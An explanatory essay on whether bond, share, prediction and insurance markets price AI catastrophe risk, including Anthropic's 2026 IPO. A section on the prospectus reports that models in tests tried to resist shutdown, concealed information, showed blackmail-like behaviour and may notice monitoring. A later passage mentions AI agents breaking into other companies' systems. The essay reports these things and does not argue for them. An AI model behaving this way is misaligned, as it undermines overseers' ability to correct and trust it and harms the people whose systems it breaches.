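Long-term real yields still look low by this standard. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, finds that real rates were already well above today's level when they began to rise during the productivity boom of the 1990s. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

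An increase in real interest rates would also be hard to interpret. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, but Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more likely causes than AI. A 2026 Reuters column links higher borrowing costs partly to an oil shock and partly to investment in AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push up interest rates even if no investor expects explosive growth or extinction. Government policy can also affect rates. Stephen Miran argued, while a governor of the Federal Reserve, that tariffs and other recent fiscal policies were pushing down the natural rate of interest, the underlying level around which real rates tend to settle (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

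Economists also disagree about whether growth from AI would raise interest rates. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker points out that AI might improve the quality of goods instead of making existing goods more plentiful. If a dollar will buy something much better in ten years, people may want to save more, which would lower interest rates.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, identifies a different reason for rates to rise. In his model, AI eventually takes over all human work, and households receive its earnings in proportion to the capital they own when that happens, so they compete to acquire capital beforehand. A household that lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of this future income, so borrowers must offer higher interest. One-year rates rise to between 10% and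 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

As households accumulate more capital, it becomes less productive, so its ordinary return falls while interest rates stay high. No household gains an advantage over the others, because they are all accumulating more. The size of the effect depends on how strongly wealth determines who controls AI, which is uncertain. Maresca also assumes that every household believes the forecasts of AI specialists, although he acknowledges that most probably do not. Still, interest rates can rise sharply in the model even though it contains no risk of extinction, so a very large rise need not reflect fear of extinction.

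### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how US government bond yields changed when developers released new models, to separate AI from other influences. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it and holding it until it is repaid, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises. The study's first version covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022 to December 2025.

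Andrews and Farboodi added up the daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, then did the same with 30 days on each side. They started before the release because outside testers sometimes have early access and information can leak. To check whether the changes were a coincidence, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields had moved around those dates.

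Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the shorter window, random dates would produce a movement this large in at least one type of bond only about 4% of the time. In the longer window, they would do so 13% of the time, too often to rule out chance by the usual standards.

The study also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Around the time of 17 of the releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier and yields fell clearly. Around the time of the other 13, the forecast moved later and yields changed little. Good news about AI progress was therefore associated with lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts.

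Investors may have become less optimistic about growth, or they may have seen less chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer mattered. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that probability would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news raised it in between, investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year, or about one in four per decade. Bond investors seem unlikely to have ever thought it was that high.

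Comparing two kinds of bond also suggests that changing fears of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases, perhaps because investors had started to expect lower inflation. The difference was only marginally significant for bonds repaid in nine years and clearer for longer-term ones.

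Other explanations do not require investors to become gloomier about the economy. AI may shift wealth from workers to shareholders, so that people who expect to lose out buy safe bonds, which lowers interest rates. Maresca proposed this in 2026, though in another of his models AI raises rates. Or wealthy shareholders may save much of what they gain, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours the last explanation. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong movement in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts against that explanation.

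Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in the study's title. Andrews and Farboodi's latest version of the study comes closer to "yes", because they argue that yields would not move around AI releases if investors thought AI was unimportant. Both answers rely on the movement in yields being real.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives a reason for doubt. He expanded the sample to 47 models by adding many more open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so there was almost no change overall. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away.

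Fear of extinction could explain Björkegren's result if investors thought open models were more dangerous, for instance because users can remove their safeguards. But investors might instead expect open models to spread profits more widely or to require different investments. The two kinds of release may also have coincided with different economic news.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Rapid growth would increase companies' future profits but, as Chow and colleagues explain, it would also raise interest rates and so reduce what those profits are worth today. Extinction risk would lower share prices. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 index or Nvidia's shares around the releases they studied.

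High prices for AI shares can be a sign of fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy richer but most households poorer. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay best when households most need money, much as fire insurance pays when a house burns down. They would prefer to own part of the private companies and founders' stakes that gain the most, but these are not for sale, so households buy listed AI shares instead and push up the price.

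The table gives some of Chen's results, with prices shown as multiples of the annual dividend. The second column gives the chance that a leap in AI would kill everyone.

| Annual chance of a leap | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 5% | 20.2 | 12.1 | 1.7 |
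| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With a 1% annual chance of a leap and no risk of extinction, AI shares would cost twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. If a fifth of leaps caused extinction, they would cost only 1.7 times as much, because the shares can't insure investors against a leap that kills them.

An investor could not infer the risk of extinction from these prices. The third and fifth rows have almost identical prices, even though the annual probability of extinction is 0.04% in one and 0.2% in the other, because a slightly higher chance of a leap offsets the difference in risk.

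The paper warrants some caution. AI agents generated most of it, although Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model, wrote the preface and corrected a few errors by hand. He says Proposition 3, which concerns when households would try to block AI development, is incorrect as written because that part of the model should have excluded extinction risk. The table does not depend on this proposition, but the table's inputs are illustrative.

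Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is consistent with his theory, but also with investors expecting technology companies to make more money. New listings such as Anthropic's could help separate the two explanations, since giving households access to more AI capital should reduce the demand for insurance.

### Why extinction has no price of its own

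A financial contract's value depends on how useful its payments would be when they arrived. Andrews and Farboodi point out that human investors presumably place no value on payments after human extinction. A contract that promised $1 billion on the day humanity died out would be worthless today, even to a trader who knew the exact date. Extinction risk can reduce the price of other long-term assets, but no asset can pay someone for predicting it.

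A trader could instead bet that interest rates will rise as other people become worried. She would sell long-term bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce the price of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by roughly 60%. But the trader profits only if other investors become frightened long enough before extinction for her to collect and spend the money. If they never do, she may lose money. Even perfect knowledge of the danger might not help her, because she also has to predict other investors' opinions.

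Someone worried that AI could end the world might benefit from borrowing, because they can spend the money immediately and never have to repay it if that happens. But lenders want income or collateral, and they charge households more than they charge governments. Someone who sees a 2% annual chance of extinction should be willing to pay about two percentage points more interest than someone who sees none. The gap between the rates on unsecured personal loans and government debt is usually much larger than that. Wealthy people can borrow at lower rates, but they can also spend their savings instead. A small group of worried people would therefore have little effect on a market in which, by Chow and colleagues' estimate, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds.

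### Whether people who expect doom should bet on it

Chow and colleagues challenged people who expect advanced AI soon to bet on it. They estimated that investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds if the market was wrong, and thought professional traders were unlikely to miss such an opportunity. At least one prominent believer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds.

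One reader of the post replied that market prices reflect only what traders think about, and doubted that many had any estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. Others found this hard to believe, because the arguments are public and some people at large trading firms follow them. But people who know the arguments may not be able to trade on them. Another reader noted that Jane Street, one of those firms, does not make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and find someone willing to provide hundreds of millions of dollars.

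Timing also makes the bet less attractive. Rates might remain low for years while the trader pays to keep her position open. Her profit might come only shortly before the catastrophe, leaving her little time to enjoy it. Chow and colleagues answer that a trader who refuses the bet for this reason must believe both that AI will overwhelm humanity very suddenly and that investors will fail to see it coming. They also argue that someone who wants to finance AI safety research can borrow for it now, without waiting for other investors to change their minds.

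Their challenge is reasonable to put to people who expect years of obvious economic upheaval before any catastrophe, since other investors would have time to react. It is much weaker against someone who expects a sudden catastrophe, and that person's refusal to bet does not show insincerity.

Two people can also bet directly on human extinction. The sceptic pays $100 now, and the believer repays $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in ten years. This is a loan at about 7% real interest. The believer expects to repay less, on average, than she received only if she puts the chance of extinction above 50%. The sceptic also has to trust the believer to have the money in ten years, so the terms reflect her creditworthiness as well as their views about AI.

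Prediction markets have the same difficulty. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct within five years is worthless to anyone who buys it. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every future where money is useful, so its price should not fall even if every trader thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction.

The quoted price could be misleading. If other investments earn 4% a year and the market pays no interest on deposits, a dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today. Nobody would have a financial reason to pay more than that for the survival contract, so the extinction contract could stay at 18 cents, which would look like an 18% forecast but reflect only the cost of tying up money.

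Forecasting websites that award points or reputation avoid the cost of tying up money, but nobody would be alive to score a correct prediction of extinction. Chow and colleagues suggest real-money markets in long-term economic growth, which could pay out while people were still alive. Markets could also cover warning signs, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but somebody would still have to judge how likely each sign was to lead to extinction.

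### Disasters that investors can survive

Investors can trade the risk of a severe disaster much more easily if they, the exchanges and the courts would survive it. A put option, for example, gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable when the market crashes. Suppose an option pays $40 if an AI-driven attack causes a crash this year, and it costs 40 cents because most investors see a 1% chance of such a crash. A trader who puts the chance at 2% would value the option at 80 cents and buy it. She would collect if the crash happened, even if nobody had agreed with her beforehand, and purchases like hers would push the price towards her estimate. Catastrophe bonds also let investors trade the risk of a defined disaster.

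Fears of a survivable disaster tend to lower real interest rates, Chow and colleagues note, because people save more to protect themselves against hard times. Under Chen's assumptions about how much households dislike risk, a 25% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to a household. A 1% annual chance of such a fall would lower the interest rate on safe bonds by about two percentage points, whereas a 1% chance of extinction would raise it by one. If investors feared both, the effects could cancel out and the bond market could look calm.

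The fall in yields around AI releases could mean that investors became less worried about extinction or more worried about a disaster they would survive. Andrews and Farboodi's simple model suggests that changes in uncertainty had little effect, but it assumes a smooth range of outcomes that largely excludes a rare, sudden collapse.

Option prices become a less reliable measure of danger as the possible disaster gets larger. The seller of a put option might go bankrupt, the exchange might close, or the government might be unable to repay its bonds. Buyers who expect any of these will pay less for protection, so its price will understate the danger even when some investors are likely to survive. Deaths affect the price only through the financial losses they cause. A developer that causes a crash pays nothing under the option contract, because the investor who sold the option covers the payout.

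## Anthropic's 2026 public offering as a test of market pricing

In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, after warning buyers that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. The sale was the largest in history, and it offers the best chance so far to see whether investors pay less for a frontier developer's shares because of the risk it creates. Unlike an option contract, a low share price can cost a dangerous developer money, because the company receives less for each new share it sells.

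### What securities law asks for

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business to potential buyers and must disclose the investment's material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes them as things that could hurt shareholders' investments. A danger to third parties therefore belongs in the prospectus if it could also cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or new regulations.

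The penalties for a misleading prospectus protect investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, and recover up to the offer price. A bystander harmed by one of the company's models would have no claim under this law. A candid warning also reduces the company's legal risk, because shareholders cannot easily complain that the company hid the danger.

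### The warning and its conditions

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the SEC, and the filing became public on 26 October. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which went public in June.

In the most widely quoted sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build, release and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if somebody misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) gives the sentence in full.

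That sentence attributes the concern to other people and gives no probability. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic made a similar claim in its own name and said it could not guarantee that its efforts to reduce the risk would succeed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the company played down the danger considerably. The prospectus contains nothing as blunt as Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade.

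Reports disagree about whether the filing describes behavior Anthropic's models have already shown. According to DMNews, the models had tried to resist shutdown and conceal information in tests, and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* treats the passage as a warning about future systems and reports that Anthropic does not claim its Claude chatbot behaves this way now. This matters to investors because a fault seen in tests is easier to assess than a hypothetical one. Even so, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its models hard to assess partly because they can be aware of monitoring. The company also told investors that the return on its safety spending was unclear.

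Anthropic usually described these dangers as risks to its business. It might develop models too quickly to make them safe, which could lead to regulation or damage its reputation. It might discover a model's abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. An accident at another developer could hurt the whole industry. AI agents could injure people or release hazardous substances, leading to lawsuits that Anthropic's insurance might not fully cover.

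Bhaskar Chakravorti objected to this focus in a Fortune article, summarised in UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*. He counted 69,800 words about risk and found that most of the public dangers appeared as potential costs to Anthropic and its shareholders. He proposed a separate statement explaining who might be harmed, who would be responsible and how victims could seek compensation. Such a statement could help people bring claims, but it would not make the company pay for harm that the courts leave uncompensated.

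### The sale and the company's value

Anthropic originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each, according to the blog post *Anthropic Has No Moat*. On 18 November it set the price at $83 and increased the offering to about 980 million shares, raising $81.3 billion. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* reports that the seven founders supplied more than 23 million of these shares, so about $2 billion of the proceeds went to them. Trading began the next day at $111.50, and the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

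Reports of the total differ because they include different sales. The $26 billion private sale brought the amount raised to $107 billion. The banks then used an option to sell extra shares, which raised it to $119.5 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) puts the offering at $93.5 billion, which is the $119.5 billion total minus the private sale.

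Estimates of Anthropic's value range from $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because the share price moved and partly because there are two ways to count the shares. One includes only existing shares. The other, the fully diluted count, adds shares the company may have to issue later, such as to employees who hold options. The Asian Age's *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* gives both valuations at a price of $88.87, which implies about 13.5 billion existing shares and 18 billion fully diluted shares. These share counts account for the other published valuations.

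| Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| $88.87 (20 November) | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The shares fell by more than 10% during their second day of trading. On 24 November they dropped below their $83 IPO price for the first time (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). They soon recovered, and by 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, MarketWatch described the stock as "on a tear" (*Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026).

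### Objections to the offering

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei in October that Anthropic's risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets". On the day Anthropic set its offering price, she accused it of failing to answer for the danger to Americans' retirement savings and called on the SEC to protect investors. Six state financial officers asked for analyses of delays of 6, 12 and 24 months.

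Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, objected on purely financial grounds. He pointed to Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments, at least $582 billion of which it cannot cancel, and to its unaudited financial results for 2026. He feared that workers and pensioners would bear the loss if the company could not pay its bills. Like Warren's concern about retirement savings, his argument is for protecting shareholders, and it would apply equally to a company whose products endangered nobody.

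Other critics questioned whether Anthropic meant what it said about safety. The campaigner Max Tegmark accused AI companies' leaders of warning publicly about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it was their competitive advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports part of this accusation, since he says the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI. David Sacks, an investor close to Donald Trump who favours faster AI development, wanted the offering halted while someone investigated the claims of the Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September.

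Before the sale, Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions, citing rules that limit what a company can say while it is selling shares. When trading opened, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He also said he hoped a safe and successful company would inspire its rivals, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. If he is right, shareholders had little reason to discount the shares for a long voluntary pause.

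### Index funds must buy

An index fund holds the shares on a list, such as the Nasdaq-100, each in proportion to its weight on the list. When Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares in that proportion, whatever their managers think of the company or of the risk that AI will kill everyone within ten years.

More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion of assets follow the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. JPMorgan expects $12.7 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Börsjättarna måste köpa Anthropic*. These estimates imply that an investor with $100,000 in such a fund would own between $750 and $1,600 of Anthropic stock.

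Index funds' purchases of Anthropic shares are small compared with the whole company, but they could still move the price because most of the shares are not yet available to trade. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. This must mean 30% of the shares available to trade, because 30% of all shares would cost about $360 billion.

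Index funds create some demand for Anthropic's shares that is unrelated to anyone's view of the company, and many savers will acquire a stake through them without reading the prospectus. The market can still respond to danger, because investors who choose their own shares can offset the funds' buying by selling when they think the price is too high.

### Shareholders have little control

*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) summarises the company's governance as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Register article reporting that the founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on matters that shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board. Mowshowitz reports that the founders control their votes through a special class of shares and can overrule the trust if employees support them. The trust would gain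 control once enough founders had left, but he considers it better suited to general governance than to AI safety.

This protects the founders from shareholders who want faster growth and from those who want more caution. A pension fund that worried about a catastrophe could write to the board or sell its shares, but it could not outvote the founders. Selling would put little immediate pressure on the company, which held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has since raised nearly as much again. The share price will matter more if Anthropic has to sell further shares to meet its spending commitments.

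Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If so, a low price could reflect either an expectation that Anthropic would give up profits for safety or concern about the dangers of AI.

### What a 5% chance of total loss does to the price

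Suppose a share would be worth $100 if nothing went wrong, but investors see a 5% chance that it will become worthless. They will pay about $95, whether the threat is a rival taking all of Anthropic's customers, which would cost people outside the company nothing, or an accident that bankrupts Anthropic and costs everyone else $16 trillion. The accident represents an expected loss to outsiders of $800 billion, but investors might deduct only slightly more for it, if it would also damage their other investments. The price would be similar if the threat were human extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that predicted it.

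A 5% deduction would still be costly for Anthropic's owners. At the offer price, it would have reduced the proceeds of the sale by about $4 billion and the fully diluted value of the company by about $79 billion. The $79 billion is roughly a tenth of the expected loss to outsiders from the $16 trillion accident.

Shareholders could lose money from a pause that made everyone much safer. If Anthropic's profits all arrived a year late, investors who require a 10% annual return would value the company about 9% lower. Suppose the pause also reduced the chance of total loss from 10% to 5%. A share worth $100 with no delay and no risk of total loss would be worth $90 if the company continued and about $86 if it paused. Investors who cared only about returns would vote to continue, even if the total loss meant human extinction.

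It would also be very difficult to find a 5% deduction for catastrophe in Anthropic's actual share price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the price reached $114.99 on the first day. Three trading days later it was below $83. At $88.87, investors were paying about 40 times the past year's sales, so a small change in expected growth could easily hide the deduction.

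### Share prices and AI safety news

Anthropic and OpenAI were both unlisted when their agents broke into other companies' systems and when OpenAI paused training in August and September, so neither had a public share price that could fall. The prospectus also came out before trading began, and its main warning was already public. The Straits Times had reported on the draft in September, and Hubinger had published his estimate earlier that month. Investors had several weeks to consider both before they agreed to pay $83.

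Larger listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft offer only indirect evidence, because they have many other businesses. The market's response to the midterm elections in November is a clearer sign that investors react to AI policy. WLRN reports that technology shares fell as investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. This suggests that investors lower their valuations to reflect costs they expect companies to bear, though opposition to data centres was also a major election issue.

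Other news makes Anthropic's first days of trading hard to interpret. Nvidia's chief executive had just lost his job in a possible spying scandal, and California had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Sinks 10% On First Full-Day Of Trading Post Nasdaq Debut* attributes the fall on 20 November to worries about AI spending, leadership at chipmakers and higher interest rates. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive returned and AI infrastructure shares surged, but Anthropic's fell (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). This suggests a cause specific to Anthropic, although the price may have been settling after the first day's excitement.

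Economists normally deal with this problem by comparing a share's movement with what the market's movement that day would predict. On 24 November Anthropic fell by 6.6% and the Nasdaq Composite index by 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). The market's fall leaves 5.2 percentage points of Anthropic's unexplained if its shares usually move in line with the index, but only 2.4 points if they usually move three times as much. Anthropic had traded for only four days, which was too short a time to tell which assumption was right.

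### Disbelief, self-interest or powerlessness

Investors may have bought the shares because they did not believe the warning. Analysts' published comments fit this explanation. Seaport Research questioned whether revenue would grow fast enough, William Blair praised the company's efficiency, and US Bank's asset managers cautioned that the price assumed "years of rapid growth". But analysts are paid to advise on returns, so their silence about extinction is weak evidence of what they believe.

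Investors could also have believed the warning and lowered their valuations by the correct amount. In a simple model, if investors require a 10% annual return on a share and expect its payments to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 20 times its next annual payment (1 divided by the five-point gap). Adding Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year widens the gap to six points and lowers the value to about 17 times the payment. If investors then raise their growth forecast from 5% to 6%, the value returns to 20 times. An investor who accepted Hubinger's estimate could therefore pay the same price as one who ignored it but expected slightly slower growth.

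Finally, some investors may have taken the danger seriously but had no effective way to act on it. Demand for the shares exceeded supply, so any that one fund refused went to another buyer. Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request it had ever made. Buying shares also gave a fund no real say in how the company is run.

These explanations can all be true of different investors. Self-interest is the simplest, because it doesn't assume that investors are uninformed or powerless. Even well-informed investors with full voting rights would have no financial reason to lower their valuations for losses that fall on other people.

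OpenAI's planned listing could provide better evidence. If both companies were listed and one had a serious accident, a fall in only that company's shares would probably mean investors expected it to pay damages or lose customers. If both companies' shares fell, investors would more likely be expecting regulation or a loss of confidence in the whole industry, and the careful developer's shareholders would lose money because of its rival's mistake.

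## Why insurers avoid the largest AI losses

Insurers have begun to charge careful customers less for cover against small AI losses, but they rarely quote a price for covering the largest ones. The capital they would need to cover a disaster would make the insurance unaffordable, and nobody could supply enough capital for an extreme one.

### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, and the cost of holding capital for bad years. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million loss. It can expect ten claims a year, costing $100 million, so each premium has to include $100,000 for losses. Selling the policies and handling claims might add $30,000 per policy.

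The insurer needs capital because some years will bring more than ten claims. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the annual cost, or its typical distance from the average, is about $31 million (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, multiplied by $10 million). To pay every claim in all but one year in 200, the insurer would have to prepare for 19 claims, or $190 million. Customers' contributions provide $100 million of that, and investors have to put up the other $90 million. If investors want an extra 10% a year for the risk, the capital costs $9 million a year, or $9,000 per policy.

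Suppose instead that all the customers rely on one AI model, and the only risk is a fault that would cost each of them $10 million at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. To meet the same standard, it needs $9.9 billion from investors, which costs $990 million a year.

An insurer can reduce this cost by spreading its customers across several models. The middle column of the table shows the result for three models, assuming each has a third of the customers and an independent 1% chance of failing each year. The insurer then has to prepare for one model to fail, at a cost of $3.3 billion, because two would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years.

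| Part of the premium, per policy | Independent losses | Three shared models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expenses | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of capital | $9,000 | $323,000 | $990,000 |
| Total premium | $139,000 | $453,000 | $1,120,000 |

Few customers would pay $1.12 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. The insurer can't solve this problem by selling more policies, because they all depend on the same model and each new policy only makes the possible disaster bigger. If the policies were independent, selling 100,000 of them would reduce the standard deviation from 31% of the expected cost to 3%.

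A one-in-200 standard can also miss a shared risk. If a tenth of each customer's risk came from the shared fault and the rest from independent accidents, the fault would strike once in 1,000 years. Because that is rarer than one year in 200, the insurer could meet the standard with about as much capital as it needs for independent losses, and the fault would still bankrupt it. The insurer itself would then be judgment-proof and have little reason to charge for the worst outcome.

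### A disaster too large for the industry

Insuring one AI developer can require more capital than insuring thousands of ordinary customers. For the $1 trillion disaster in the earlier example, the expected loss was $10 billion a year. The insurer would also need $990 billion of capital, which would add $99 billion a year at the same 10% rate. The annual premium would then be at least $109 billion, more than the developer's $100 billion of assets.

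An insurer's capacity is the capital it is willing to commit to a kind of risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that every individual insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also warned that it might be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms "or at all", according to the National Law Review.

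Like the filing's other warnings, these sentences also protect Anthropic legally, so they do not show that insurers had turned it away. But Trout's estimate of what commercial insurers could cover supports them. It is roughly $20 billion, a fiftieth of the $1 trillion disaster.

### The nine criteria of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published its nine criteria in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI, which produces material such as text, images and code.

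| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation can be very expensive |
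| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate how often they occur | Little history so far, though claims should become more common |
| Information asymmetry | Roughly the same knowledge as the customer | Insurers struggle to check how customers use and control AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes the price beyond some small firms' means |
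| Acceptable limits | Cover large enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large payments |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce biased or harmful content |
| Legal permissibility | Settled law on what a policy may cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The Geneva Association judged that generative AI fails three criteria, strains five and meets one, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank. The failures are maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (One passage of the CSIS paper lists loss frequency instead of average loss, but the Geneva Association's own summary agrees with the list given here.)

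The Geneva Association describes these ratings as "inherently subjective". It considered only the risks to businesses from generative AI, not wider dangers to society, so the difficulties it found arise even for losses far smaller than a civilisational one.

An insurer can limit its loss on a single policy, but that limit offers little protection if thousands of policyholders claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the past 12 months' fees. A fault in its model could therefore lead thousands of customers to claim on their own insurance.

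According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But he thinks they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. At $10 million each, 10,000 losses would cost $100 billion.

The average loss is hard to estimate because AI claims vary so much in size. CSIS gives examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Its examples in between are a $25 million fraud that used fake video of executives to deceive the engineering firm Arup, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. An insurer could sell separate cover for chatbot mistakes, fraud, defamation and copyright, and each would have a narrower range of losses,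 so CSIS overstates the problem when it concludes that any premium is a guess.

### Hidden risks and outdated information

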